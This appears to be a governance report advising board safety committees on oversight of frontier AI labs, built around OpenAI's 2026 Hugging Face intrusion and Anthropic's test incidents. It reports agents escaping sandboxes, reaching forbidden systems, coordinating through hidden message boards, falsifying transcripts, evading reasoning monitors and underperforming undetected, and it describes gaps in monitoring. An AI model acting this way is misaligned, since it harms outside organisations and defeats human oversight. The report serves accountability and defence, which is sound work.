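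OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do at full strength. That is a sound reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking, since blocking would change the score, but not to leave out a monitor that only reads. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most risky. Computing overhead may also have been a factor. OpenAI says its newer monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it watches.

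A director would struggle to work out from these accounts what the old monitoring covered. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs. Eight days later, it described the coverage as "many" of those training runs and "a significant majority" of internal coding use. Its technical report, published the same day, described a focus on coding "rather than research workloads". These descriptions may be compatible, but none includes a percentage. In June, the most useful question would have been which activity had no monitor and what the models could do there.

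A company's own rules can contain the same gap. The risk processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has released. They apply to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Management could report full compliance with the framework and still leave out a lot of internal testing.

OpenAI also says that its currently deployed monitoring system, had it been running at the time, would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This may well be right, since some agents wrote openly that they were attacking a third party, probably without authorisation. But the claim deserves less weight than it seems to, for several reasons.

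OpenAI's test used the August system, not the one it had in July. In the August system, detectors first inspect the model's internal activity, then pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. While reviewing old transcripts, OpenAI also used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitor's recall for that kind of behaviour. The company does not say whether the deployed system includes those improvements. If it does, OpenAI tested the monitor on the same case it had tuned it to catch, and a good result is weak evidence that it would catch the next incident, which may look quite different.

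OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the claim. The agents were taking a hacking test, so even well-behaved ones did things that would look alarming anywhere else. A monitor sensitive enough to flag the first relevant message might have raised thousands of other alarms that week. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and no one had stopped the test in response to the June alert. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If they followed that rule, a day's warning would be more than enough.

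OpenAI names no outsider who checked this claim. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of their work. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, so a committee should ask which records OpenAI used for its retrospective test.

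In a better test, the company would freeze the monitor, and someone other than its developers would run it on incidents the developers had not seen, mixed with ordinary traffic from the same kind of work. The report would then give both recall and false alarms.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean test record may be weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. More tests of the same kind do not solve this, because the 3/n bound shrinks but still covers only failures in tests the model can recognise.

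Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to state more clearly that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI now says readers should weigh that absence alongside the failures that remain, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

The revision also explains "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result's intended meaning. OpenAI currently measures such reasoning only when the model writes it down, so a low count could mean that models rarely reason this way or that they usually don't write it down.

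The July incident shows how much a model's beliefs about its grader can affect what it does. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check.

Monitoring can also alter the evidence. Merely telling Astra that a monitor was present could lead it to shorten its written reasoning disproportionately, according to a passage of the system card quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

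### Reasoning that becomes harder to monitor

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on the model writing down what matters. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI describing this property, monitorability, as the extent to which the written reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI tests this in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it gives the model an incentive to evade the monitor.

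Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it considers Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

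The model's design may be part of the reason. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a technique called recurrent depth, in which some of the model's reasoning never appears in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused the publication that first reported this of causing undue alarm. But Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

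A training mistake could have a similar effect. If a company rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded models' reasoning during training and shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research. The response, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, warns of the consequences if companies do not learn to prevent such errors before they affect several frontier models.

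A monitor may raise fewer flags because a model misbehaved less or because the monitor missed more. According to the OpenAI system card, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's other tests support the conclusion that Astra misbehaved less. But the number of true flags would also halve, with no change in behaviour, if the monitor's recall (the share of misbehaviour it catches) fell from 90% to 45%. A fall that large is probably not the explanation here, because monitors read actions as well as reasoning. Directors still need to know the monitor's recall on both models before treating a drop in flags as good news.

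A recall figure applies to a particular monitor paired with a particular model, so the company needs to measure recall again when it replaces the model. A committee can ask for the same measure each time to see a trend. OpenAI has published many of its monitorability tests and the code for its scoring metric, though it left out some tests that rely on private or restricted data.

### The minimum statement for each control

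For each important control, a director needs six facts, which fit on half a page. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

| Item | What the report should give | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The harm the control addresses, and how quickly it must act | Flag any attempt by a model under test to reach an outside address, and alert staff within 30 minutes |
| Coverage | The share of activity on which it ran, the unit of measurement, and what it left out | 70% of activity with tools, by computing time; did not run on hacking tests |
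| Test | What somebody did to check it, and who did it | The internal team planted 300 attempts that the monitor's developers had not seen |
| Result | Successes, failures and false alarms, against a threshold set beforehand | Flagged 285 of 300 (95%) against a threshold of 90%; 40 false alarms a day |
| Uncertainty | The statistical range, and the reasons the test may not match real conditions | Recall on attempts like these is probably between 92% and 97%; the model wrote that it might be in a test in 36 runs |
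| Date | When the test took place, and what has changed since | Tested 1–12 September; the company replaced the model on 20 September and has not repeated the test |

This monitor passed its test comfortably, but it never ran on the hacking tests, and nobody knows how well it works on the current model. A director who read only the result would not learn this and would move on to the next item.

Management will not be able to complete every line for every control, especially in the first year. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor whose scope of work is restricted must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. A committee could apply a milder version of this rule by requiring the result line to read "not known" for any control that nobody has tested.

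## Which failures must reach the committee, and how fast

A statement of coverage and test results shows directors how a control performed over a past quarter. Some failures can't wait for the next quarterly paper, and the committee has to decide in advance which ones. OpenAI's experience between May and July 2026 is the best public evidence for that decision, because the company has published a timeline, often exact to the minute, and its staff saw warning signs weeks before the models broke into Hugging Face.

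### Findings, near misses and incidents

A finding is a recorded fault in a control, whether or not the fault has led to an incident. If an engineer notices that a monitor is switched off for hacking tests, that is a finding even if no model has misbehaved.

A near miss is an event in which a control failed but no serious harm followed. If serious harm followed, to the company or to anyone else, the event is an incident. People will argue about what counts as serious, so a committee should settle some cases beforehand. For example, it could treat any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems as an incident, whatever the damage.

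A company can grade an event's severity by the harm that occurred or by the harm that could plausibly have occurred, and the two grades can differ widely. When OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the visible harm was a short outage. But the agents also had administrator control of a service between their sandbox and the internet, so the potential harm was much greater.

If management reports only actual harm, directors miss most of the evidence. Suppose each control failure has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. On average, 19 near misses (0.95/0.05) will come before the first incident, and the directors will hear about none of them.

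The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the odds stay the same from one failure to the next. With AI models, the odds may get worse. OpenAI found that the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion had trained during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. In one training run that contributed to that model, probing of systems outside the task became more frequent as training went on, and some of that probing earned rewards. An unaddressed near miss can therefore teach the model to repeat the behavior.

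### Three delays

Before anyone with authority can act on a failure, three periods have to pass:

- The detection delay runs from the event until someone at the company notices it.
- The understanding delay runs from that moment until someone grasps what the event means.
- The escalation delay runs from then until the news reaches a person who can stop the activity or, for the committee's purposes, a director.

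Companies tend to respond to an incident by buying better monitoring, which mostly helps them detect problems sooner, not understand them sooner. Legal deadlines often don't speed up understanding either. New York's 72-hour deadline starts only once a company has worked out what it has seen, so a company that takes six weeks to do that can still meet it.

### Who knew what at OpenAI

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, which gives times in UTC.

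| Date (2026) | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes the first known file to the internal package store | Nobody appears to have noticed |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message there for other agents | Nobody appears to have noticed |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet | Around this date, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
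| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the store; a security tool flags network scanning | Responders trace the scanning to a hacking test and find the message board; on-call staff advise that stopping is not required |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic crashes the store | Responders open a security incident and find the administrator-level compromise |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | Leaders responsible for detection and response had not grasped the message board's existence or significance on 5–6 July |
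| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board | Nobody appears to have noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody appears to have noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert at 12:03 | Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
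| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, and tells the public a day later |

The entries for 27 June and 5 July are hard to reconcile with a working escalation process. Responders knew about the message board in June, but the leaders in charge of the response still did not know eight days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI more or less agrees, conceding in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary, published the same day, it changed "could" to "should".

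Outsiders have checked only part of this chronology. Wijk and colleagues date the main message board to the evening of 8 July, about five hours after agents set up a smaller one. That fits OpenAI's timestamp of 16:01 for the first message after the rebuild. They also date the start of the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July. But OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later, and the company's response was out of scope. OpenAI is the only source for the May dates and for everything about who knew what inside the company.

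### Where the time went

From the first message to the day OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face, 69 days passed. The three delays varied a great deal between events:

| Event | Detection delay | Understanding delay | Escalation delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message between agents, 12 May | About two weeks | About a month until responders connected the board with hacking tests; its full significance took longer | Response leaders still unaware eight days after that |
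| Forbidden internet access, 26 May | Probably a few days at most | OpenAI had not grasped the wider implications by 5 July, about 40 days later | Not public |
| Entry into Hugging Face's systems, 11 July | Eight days | About one day | Executives received regular reports during the response; the committee was involved by 24 July |

The internet access case is the most instructive because a team saw forbidden connections at about the time agents first made them. A better monitor would have saved OpenAI a few days, but the company lost about six weeks because nobody with authority understood what the team had seen.

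How OpenAI classified the problem probably contributed. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and only later as a case of models pursuing tasks in ways nobody intended. The response of 5–6 July was respectable by a security team's standards. Staff took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weakness and reported it to the software's developer. But a security team has less reason to ask why the models sought administrator access, or whether they would try again by another route. The models regained internet access within about a day of the tests resuming.

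The intrusion itself could easily have taken longer to detect. The alert on 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems, and staff at first saw no link to Hugging Face. They saw the link a day later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

### When the committee heard

OpenAI has not disclosed when anyone first told the Safety and Security Committee about any of this. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) on 24 July that the committee was overseeing the company's review, so the members knew by then. The same statement now appears on the page where OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, but the company may have added it later. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed of the earlier failures and what the committee did in response.

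The earlier failures may not have reached the committee. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. This is evidence that the committee can influence releases. But the model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release, so it may never have had that kind of review. Kolter is also entitled to the information the company's directors regularly receive, but that would not have helped if nobody had told the directors about the failures either.

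### Anthropic's three incidents

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed, a Claude model had reached the internet and entered the systems of a real organisation. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest cases dated from April.

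The models had not broken out of anything. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. They differed in how they behaved once there were signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company's systems and carried on. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of that company's data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact.
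- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the roughly one hour it was available. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

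Anthropic began the review on Thursday 23 July and halted all its hacking tests the same day. By Friday it had identified all three incidents. On Monday it notified Irregular and began notifying the affected organisations, though it could reach only two of them at first. The understanding delay was about a day, and the first notifications went out three days later. The detection delay was much longer, even though the evidence was already in the transcripts. It lasted between 12 and 16 weeks, depending on when in April the first case occurred.

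The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so a company cannot count on victims to alert it. Anthropic does not mention its board in its account, so how long escalation to its Safety and Risk Committee took is also unknown.

Anthropic regards these events as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That may be fair, although Opus 4.7's decision to carry on doesn't quite fit that reading. Either way, the label should not decide whether directors hear about the events. If a committee asked only for alignment failures, management could leave out all three in good faith.

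### Rules tested against the dates

OpenAI plans to adopt severity-based triggers for escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and circumvention of another organisation's security. It also promises to settle who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. But the plan does not specify when to tell directors, so a committee would need its own rules. Using OpenAI's dates, the table shows how many days each of five possible rules would have left before agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

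| Rule | First report under the rule | Days before the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event: if a model gains access, credentials or contact with other agents that it should not have, the chair hears within 24 hours, even if no harm followed | About 27 May | 45 |
| Repetition: a second event involving the same system within 60 days goes to the chair, however minor | 27 June | 14 |
| Disagreement: if one responder wants to stop an activity and others overrule them, the chair hears the same day | None on the public evidence | – |
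| Time limit: if nobody can explain an event within 72 hours of detection, it goes up a level anyway | About 29 May | 43 |
| Direct route: any employee can report to the chair without going through management | Depends on whether anyone would have used it | – |

The rule based on type of event works best because it requires very little of the people on duty. In late May the internal team needed only to recognise that an agent was on the internet when it should not have been, and did not need to understand the message board.

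The repetition rule is more fragile. The late-May observation and the alert of 27 June were about 32 days apart, so a 30-day window would not have linked them, and the rule would first have applied on 5 July. The rule also works only if every team records events in the same register. Otherwise each team sees its own event as the first, which may be roughly what happened here.

On the public evidence, the disagreement rule would not have helped, because OpenAI does not report that anyone objected to the advice of 27 June. The staff may all have agreed. A stricter version would require a second person, with no stake in the test's schedule, to approve any decision to continue after a confirmed breach, even if no one objected. The chair would then see the decision and the reason for it.

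The time limit has to run from detection. Even then, 72 hours is too slow when a company is about to restart an activity. Responders opened the security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, so a 72-hour limit would have expired on the evening of 8 July, when the agents were already back on the internet. A 24-hour limit would have expired on the evening of 6 July, before the tests resumed. It also seems sensible to bar anyone from restarting an activity after a breach until the committee has received the report.

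Responders should handle the shortest deadlines because directors are too slow to meet them. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own storage. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts would have required a pause by 12:33, about two hours before that theft, if staff had put this alert in the top category. It is uncertain whether they would have, because the alert concerned unusual use of credentials and looked fairly ordinary.

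Anthropic's case shows the need for a sixth rule, because the first five cannot apply to an event that nobody has detected. When another developer discloses a serious failure, management should search its own records for the same failure and report the result to the committee by a set date, even if it finds nothing.

### Going around management

A direct route to the chair would probably have made little difference in late May or on 27 June. The people involved do not seem to have realised how serious the events were, so they had no reason to bypass their managers. But somebody may have seen the pattern. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The direct route is for an employee who has noticed such a pattern and cannot get a manager to act.

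California requires large developers to share anonymous employee reports with directors, which is useful, but it lets them do so only once a quarter. A warning filed in late May could lawfully have reached the board in August. For urgent matters, a committee would need a channel that the chair or an outside lawyer reads and that managers cannot access. Contractors and outside evaluators should be able to use it too, since Irregular's staff, for example, were as well placed as Anthropic's to notice the open connection.

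People also have to believe the channel is safe to use, and a dispute at OpenAI has put that in doubt. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that both men say the company objected to their communication with outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and had asked IT to remove.

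OpenAI says all three fired researchers broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". No independent body has published a finding on who is right.

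Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. They argue that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure which conduct the company still permits. This is a problem for the committee even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who fear for their jobs will report less, and directors cannot easily tell whether employees are silent because they are afraid or because they have nothing to report.

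Directors could investigate without relying on management's version. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Board members know whether that is true. The committee could also ask someone independent of management to review the dismissal files. In future, it could require the company to tell the chair before dismissing anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. This rule would not protect an employee who had really mishandled secrets, but it would make a minor breach harder to use as a pretext.

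### Would directors drown in reports?

With low thresholds, directors may receive so many reports that they stop reading them, and managers may come to treat telling the board as a substitute for dealing with the problem. A committee that asked to see every alert, including false alarms, would bring both problems on itself.

The rules above apply to confirmed events, which the available figures suggest are much rarer. Anthropic found unauthorised entry in six of the runs it reviewed, or about one in every 23,500, and those six runs made up three events. At OpenAI, the chair would have received perhaps five messages under these rules between late May and 20 July: the late-May observation, the scanning in June, the crash, the July alert and the link to Hugging Face.

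That count is probably too flattering, since it includes only events that looked important enough to publish afterwards. OpenAI's staff may have seen many similar events that came to nothing. Failed attempts are certainly more common than successes, and OpenAI describes cheating on tasks as a constant problem, mostly looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code. Such attempts belong in the quarterly report as a rate, with a note if the rate is rising. The chair needs to hear promptly when an attempt succeeds or when a model tries something staff have not seen before.

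Most of these messages can go to the chair alone. Each can be half a page on what happened, what nobody yet understands, whether the activity is still running and, if so, who decided to let it continue. Incidents should go to every member immediately, as should any near miss that the chair thinks could have become a serious incident. The rest can go in a list for the next meeting.

It also makes sense to start with low reporting thresholds and raise them later. After six months of receiving too much, a committee can see which kinds of reports led to no action and drop them. A committee that started with high thresholds would have no comparable record of what it had missed.

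## How directors can tell that a failure was fixed

A chair who hears of a failure promptly will usually hear soon afterwards that management has fixed it. Managers may well believe this and be wrong. OpenAI's staff repaired a compromised service on 5 and 6 July 2026 and resumed their hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July.

### The steps of a fix

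Remediation takes six steps, and people under pressure tend to stop after the third.

1. Contain the failure. Staff stop the activity and remove whatever the model left behind, which is harder than it sounds. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload that used the model family behind the Hugging Face break-in. Six days later it shut down another version that it had missed. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in a cache.
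2. Find the cause. This includes the reason nobody acted sooner, as well as the technical fault.
3. Correct the cause. The correction has to reach the systems people actually use. The developers of Brotli, a common data compression tool, fixed a flaw in its source code in February without knowing that it was a security risk. They released no new version at the time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so users remained exposed until OpenAI's agents found the flaw months later.
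4. Look for the same weakness elsewhere.
5. Retest. Somebody tries to make the control fail again, under conditions at least as hard as those of real use.
6. Verify closure. A person who did not make the fix examines the retest or repeats it, and only then closes the finding.

The first three steps are actions, and managers can truthfully report them as complete while the risk is as high as before. A report's wording often shows that it covers only actions. For example, "We rebuilt the server" describes work that somebody did. A committee should ask for every finding to end with a statement about the system's current state that somebody else can test, such as "Agents in this environment cannot reach the internet."

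### The July repair

By the evening of 6 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the package store, OpenAI staff had rebuilt it, withdrawn the shared credentials, blocked the flawed routes and told the supplier. A manager could have accurately recorded all of this in a register that evening, but marking the failure "closed" would arguably have been wrong. The repair did some good, since agents tried to get administrator rights again on 9 July and failed. They succeeded on 13 July through a different flaw.

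But a director who read that entry would not have learned that agents could still get out. The repair also restricted the requests that agents could make to the store, which seemed to work at first. OpenAI's timeline records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, about 12 hours after the rebuilt store came online.

Three failed attempts are weak evidence that the failure was fixed. Even if the attempts were independent, a barrier that let through 63% of attempts would have had about a one in twenty chance of stopping all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The first success came 47 hours after the rebuild.

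The entry would also have omitted the message board. Rebuilding the store erased the board as a side effect, but the agents soon made another, this time leaving messages in folder names instead of in files. Deleting the messages did not remove the agents' ability to communicate this way, because they can use almost any shared service they can write to as a message board.

The director also would not have known about other places with the same weakness. Agents had been coordinating on a second copy of the store since 17 June. On 26 May, in an unrelated workload, agents had used a separate web cache to build a relay to the internet. A search for similar weaknesses would have had to cover every shared service, and OpenAI's accounts contain no sign that anyone did one in early July.

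Finally, nobody had established why the agents tried to escape the sandbox. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for other routes, so restarting the same test recreated the conditions that had led to the escape attempts. The entry could at least have read "cause of the behaviour unknown", even though responders could not fairly have been expected to find the cause in two days.

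A fairly simple test would probably have exposed the problem. Staff could have connected the rebuilt store to an offline copy of the test environment, with decoys in place of the internet, and told the same model to reach an outside address or another agent by any route it could find. The test would have needed roughly as many agents as the real run and at least as much time as agents had previously taken to find a route. Since the agents got out within about a day of the restart, two days at similar scale might have been enough. But finding a route depends partly on luck, so a test in which no agent succeeded would not have proved that the problem was fixed.

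### What the companies announced in August

It is not entirely clear which failures OpenAI's new safeguards were meant to correct. When the company announced them on 18 August, it told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When it described them further on 26 August, it presented them as a response to the incident and, separately, to the abilities of its next model, Astra. Both are reasonable motives, but a committee needs to know which finding each measure addresses. Otherwise management can complete a long list of improvements and leave a particular failure unfixed.

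Anthropic also had failures to correct after its models entered three organisations' systems. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external hacking tests and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) also noted that Anthropic had paused some of its training.

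A director could not verify any of these measures from the announcement alone, because it is management's own account. With access inside the company, some would be much easier to verify than others.

| Measure | What the company announced | What a director would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Wider monitoring (OpenAI) | Monitoring is now mandatory for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools | The share of that activity the monitors covered last quarter, and a list of what they missed |
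| Isolation (OpenAI) | Stronger sandboxes and two separate layers of network barriers | The result of an attack on the finished system |
| 30-minute rule (OpenAI) | Staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | The times of every severe alert, notification and pause, plus the result of an unannounced drill |
| Authority to stop and restart (OpenAI) | Clearer rules on who may do either | The document, with names and deputies |
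| Pauses (Anthropic) | A halt to external hacking tests and a pause in higher-risk training | What staff changed before each activity resumed, and how they tested it |

The last column's entry for the rule on authority is short because directors could settle that rule in an afternoon. OpenAI's two documents differ on how much of this work was done. Its summary lists clearer rules on stopping and restarting among the actions it has taken, while its technical report says that a new protocol "will" clarify who decides. The technical report also includes tools OpenAI "is developing" in several lists headed "Changes made". A committee paper should list finished and unfinished work separately.

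Under the 30-minute rule, an hour could also pass before anyone has to pause anything. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

Outsiders have supplied something close to a baseline for monitoring. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July. They estimate that the monitoring system covered 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, as CNA reported in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. That leaves 6% to 25% outside the system, not counting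 any activity the monitor should have read but did not.

OpenAI's August requirement uses a different cut-off for models than that estimate and applies to training and tests, so a director cannot compare the two directly. The company would have to repeat the measurement in the same units.

The two evaluators, METR and Redwood, also found settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, and an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators have not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A register would list these patches as complete but not yet verified.

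### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on outside addresses and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* attributes the bypass to a configuration error.

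The September failure repeated the July one in outcome but not in cause. In July the agents exploited unknown flaws in a software product, and in September somebody had made a setup error. A register sorted by outcome would show that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission at least three times in four months, while one sorted by cause would list July and September as unrelated findings that had each happened once.

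Sorting failures by outcome seems the better choice for a committee, because OpenAI had described its correction in terms of outcomes. In August it wrote that its new controls should prevent the compromise of a single workload or service from opening a path to the internet. According to the public description, a single configuration error opened such a path in September. OpenAI's technical report had warned that accidental gaps often appear through human error, or through several unrelated changes over days or weeks. A verified fix can therefore stop working, so a report that closes a failure should give a date for the next test.

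Evidence also suggests that OpenAI had become faster at noticing and stopping problems. In July, agents were back on the internet for more than 11 days before responders began to shut down the tests. In September, if the published dates are right, the pause began on the day of the escape. The difference is large, although one event is limited evidence.

Better detection also makes a company's record look worse for a while. Since July, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. If these findings were charted by date of discovery, the agents' behaviour would seem to get much worse in the autumn, although some of the activity may be months old. The committee therefore needs to know both when each incident happened and when someone discovered it.

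So the September failure looks like a repeat finding with a new cause, and the company handled it much faster. A director could credit management for the speed and still reopen the August item on isolation.

### What OpenAI knew when it resumed

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October and explained why on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, a test close to the one it could have used in July.

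According to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to keep them apart. These abilities had caused the damage in July, and the agents still had them after a month or more of work on isolation. However, this was a harsher test than ordinary training, because the agents were told to escape and had a lot of computing power. OpenAI says it patched the software, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring before it resumed.

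Its main reassurance is that the agents found no way onto the internet that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from OpenAI's monitors. There could still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would have noticed. An easy route is tolerable only if the monitors cover nearly everything and somebody responds in time. The case for resuming therefore depends partly on monitoring and response, and a director would need separate evidence that these work.

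Neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times reports how many routes the agents found or whether they attacked again after the last patch. The second fact matters more, because finding and patching ten routes would show that the search worked but not how many routes are left. A new attack that finds nothing would be better evidence of a fix, particularly if it uses as much computing power as the search that found the ten.

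### A register of what remains unfixed

A remediation register lists findings and the progress made in correcting each one. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, offers a good public model. It makes recommendations to companies, regulators and trade bodies, and publishes the status of each one. The Board's members vote on the status, so a company that has to make a change cannot decide for itself that the change is complete.

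The Board's categories also distinguish closing a recommendation from getting a satisfactory response. The Board can close a recommendation as "acceptable action" or "unacceptable action", and it can record that the response to an open one is unacceptable so far. It cannot force anyone to comply, whereas a board committee with powers like those of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require a correction.

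Four statuses could be enough for a frontier developer's committee: open, action complete but not verified, verified closed, and risk accepted. The table below lists the other fields in an entry. Its right-hand column fills them in for the July repair as of 7 July, using facts OpenAI has since published.

| Field | What it should contain | The July repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The technical fault, and why people missed or misread it | A flaw in how the package store issued credentials; reason for the agents' behaviour unknown |
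| Owner | One executive, by name | Not public |
| Deadline | The original date, which stays visible if management moves it | Not public |
| Interim protection | What limits the harm until someone has verified the fix | New restrictions on the store; hacking tests running again |
| Same weakness elsewhere | The systems staff searched, and what they found | No search mentioned; a second copy of the store had carried messages since 17 June |
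| Evidence of retest | Who attacked the fix, how hard and with what result | Three failed attempts to reach outside addresses; no deliberate attack mentioned |
| Repeat findings | Earlier findings with the same outcome | Forbidden internet access, which a team saw in late May |
| Risk accepted | What remains, who accepted it, and when the acceptance expires | No name published |

An entry filled in like this could hardly be marked "closed". The empty fields provide most of the useful information, so the committee should not allow management to remove them.

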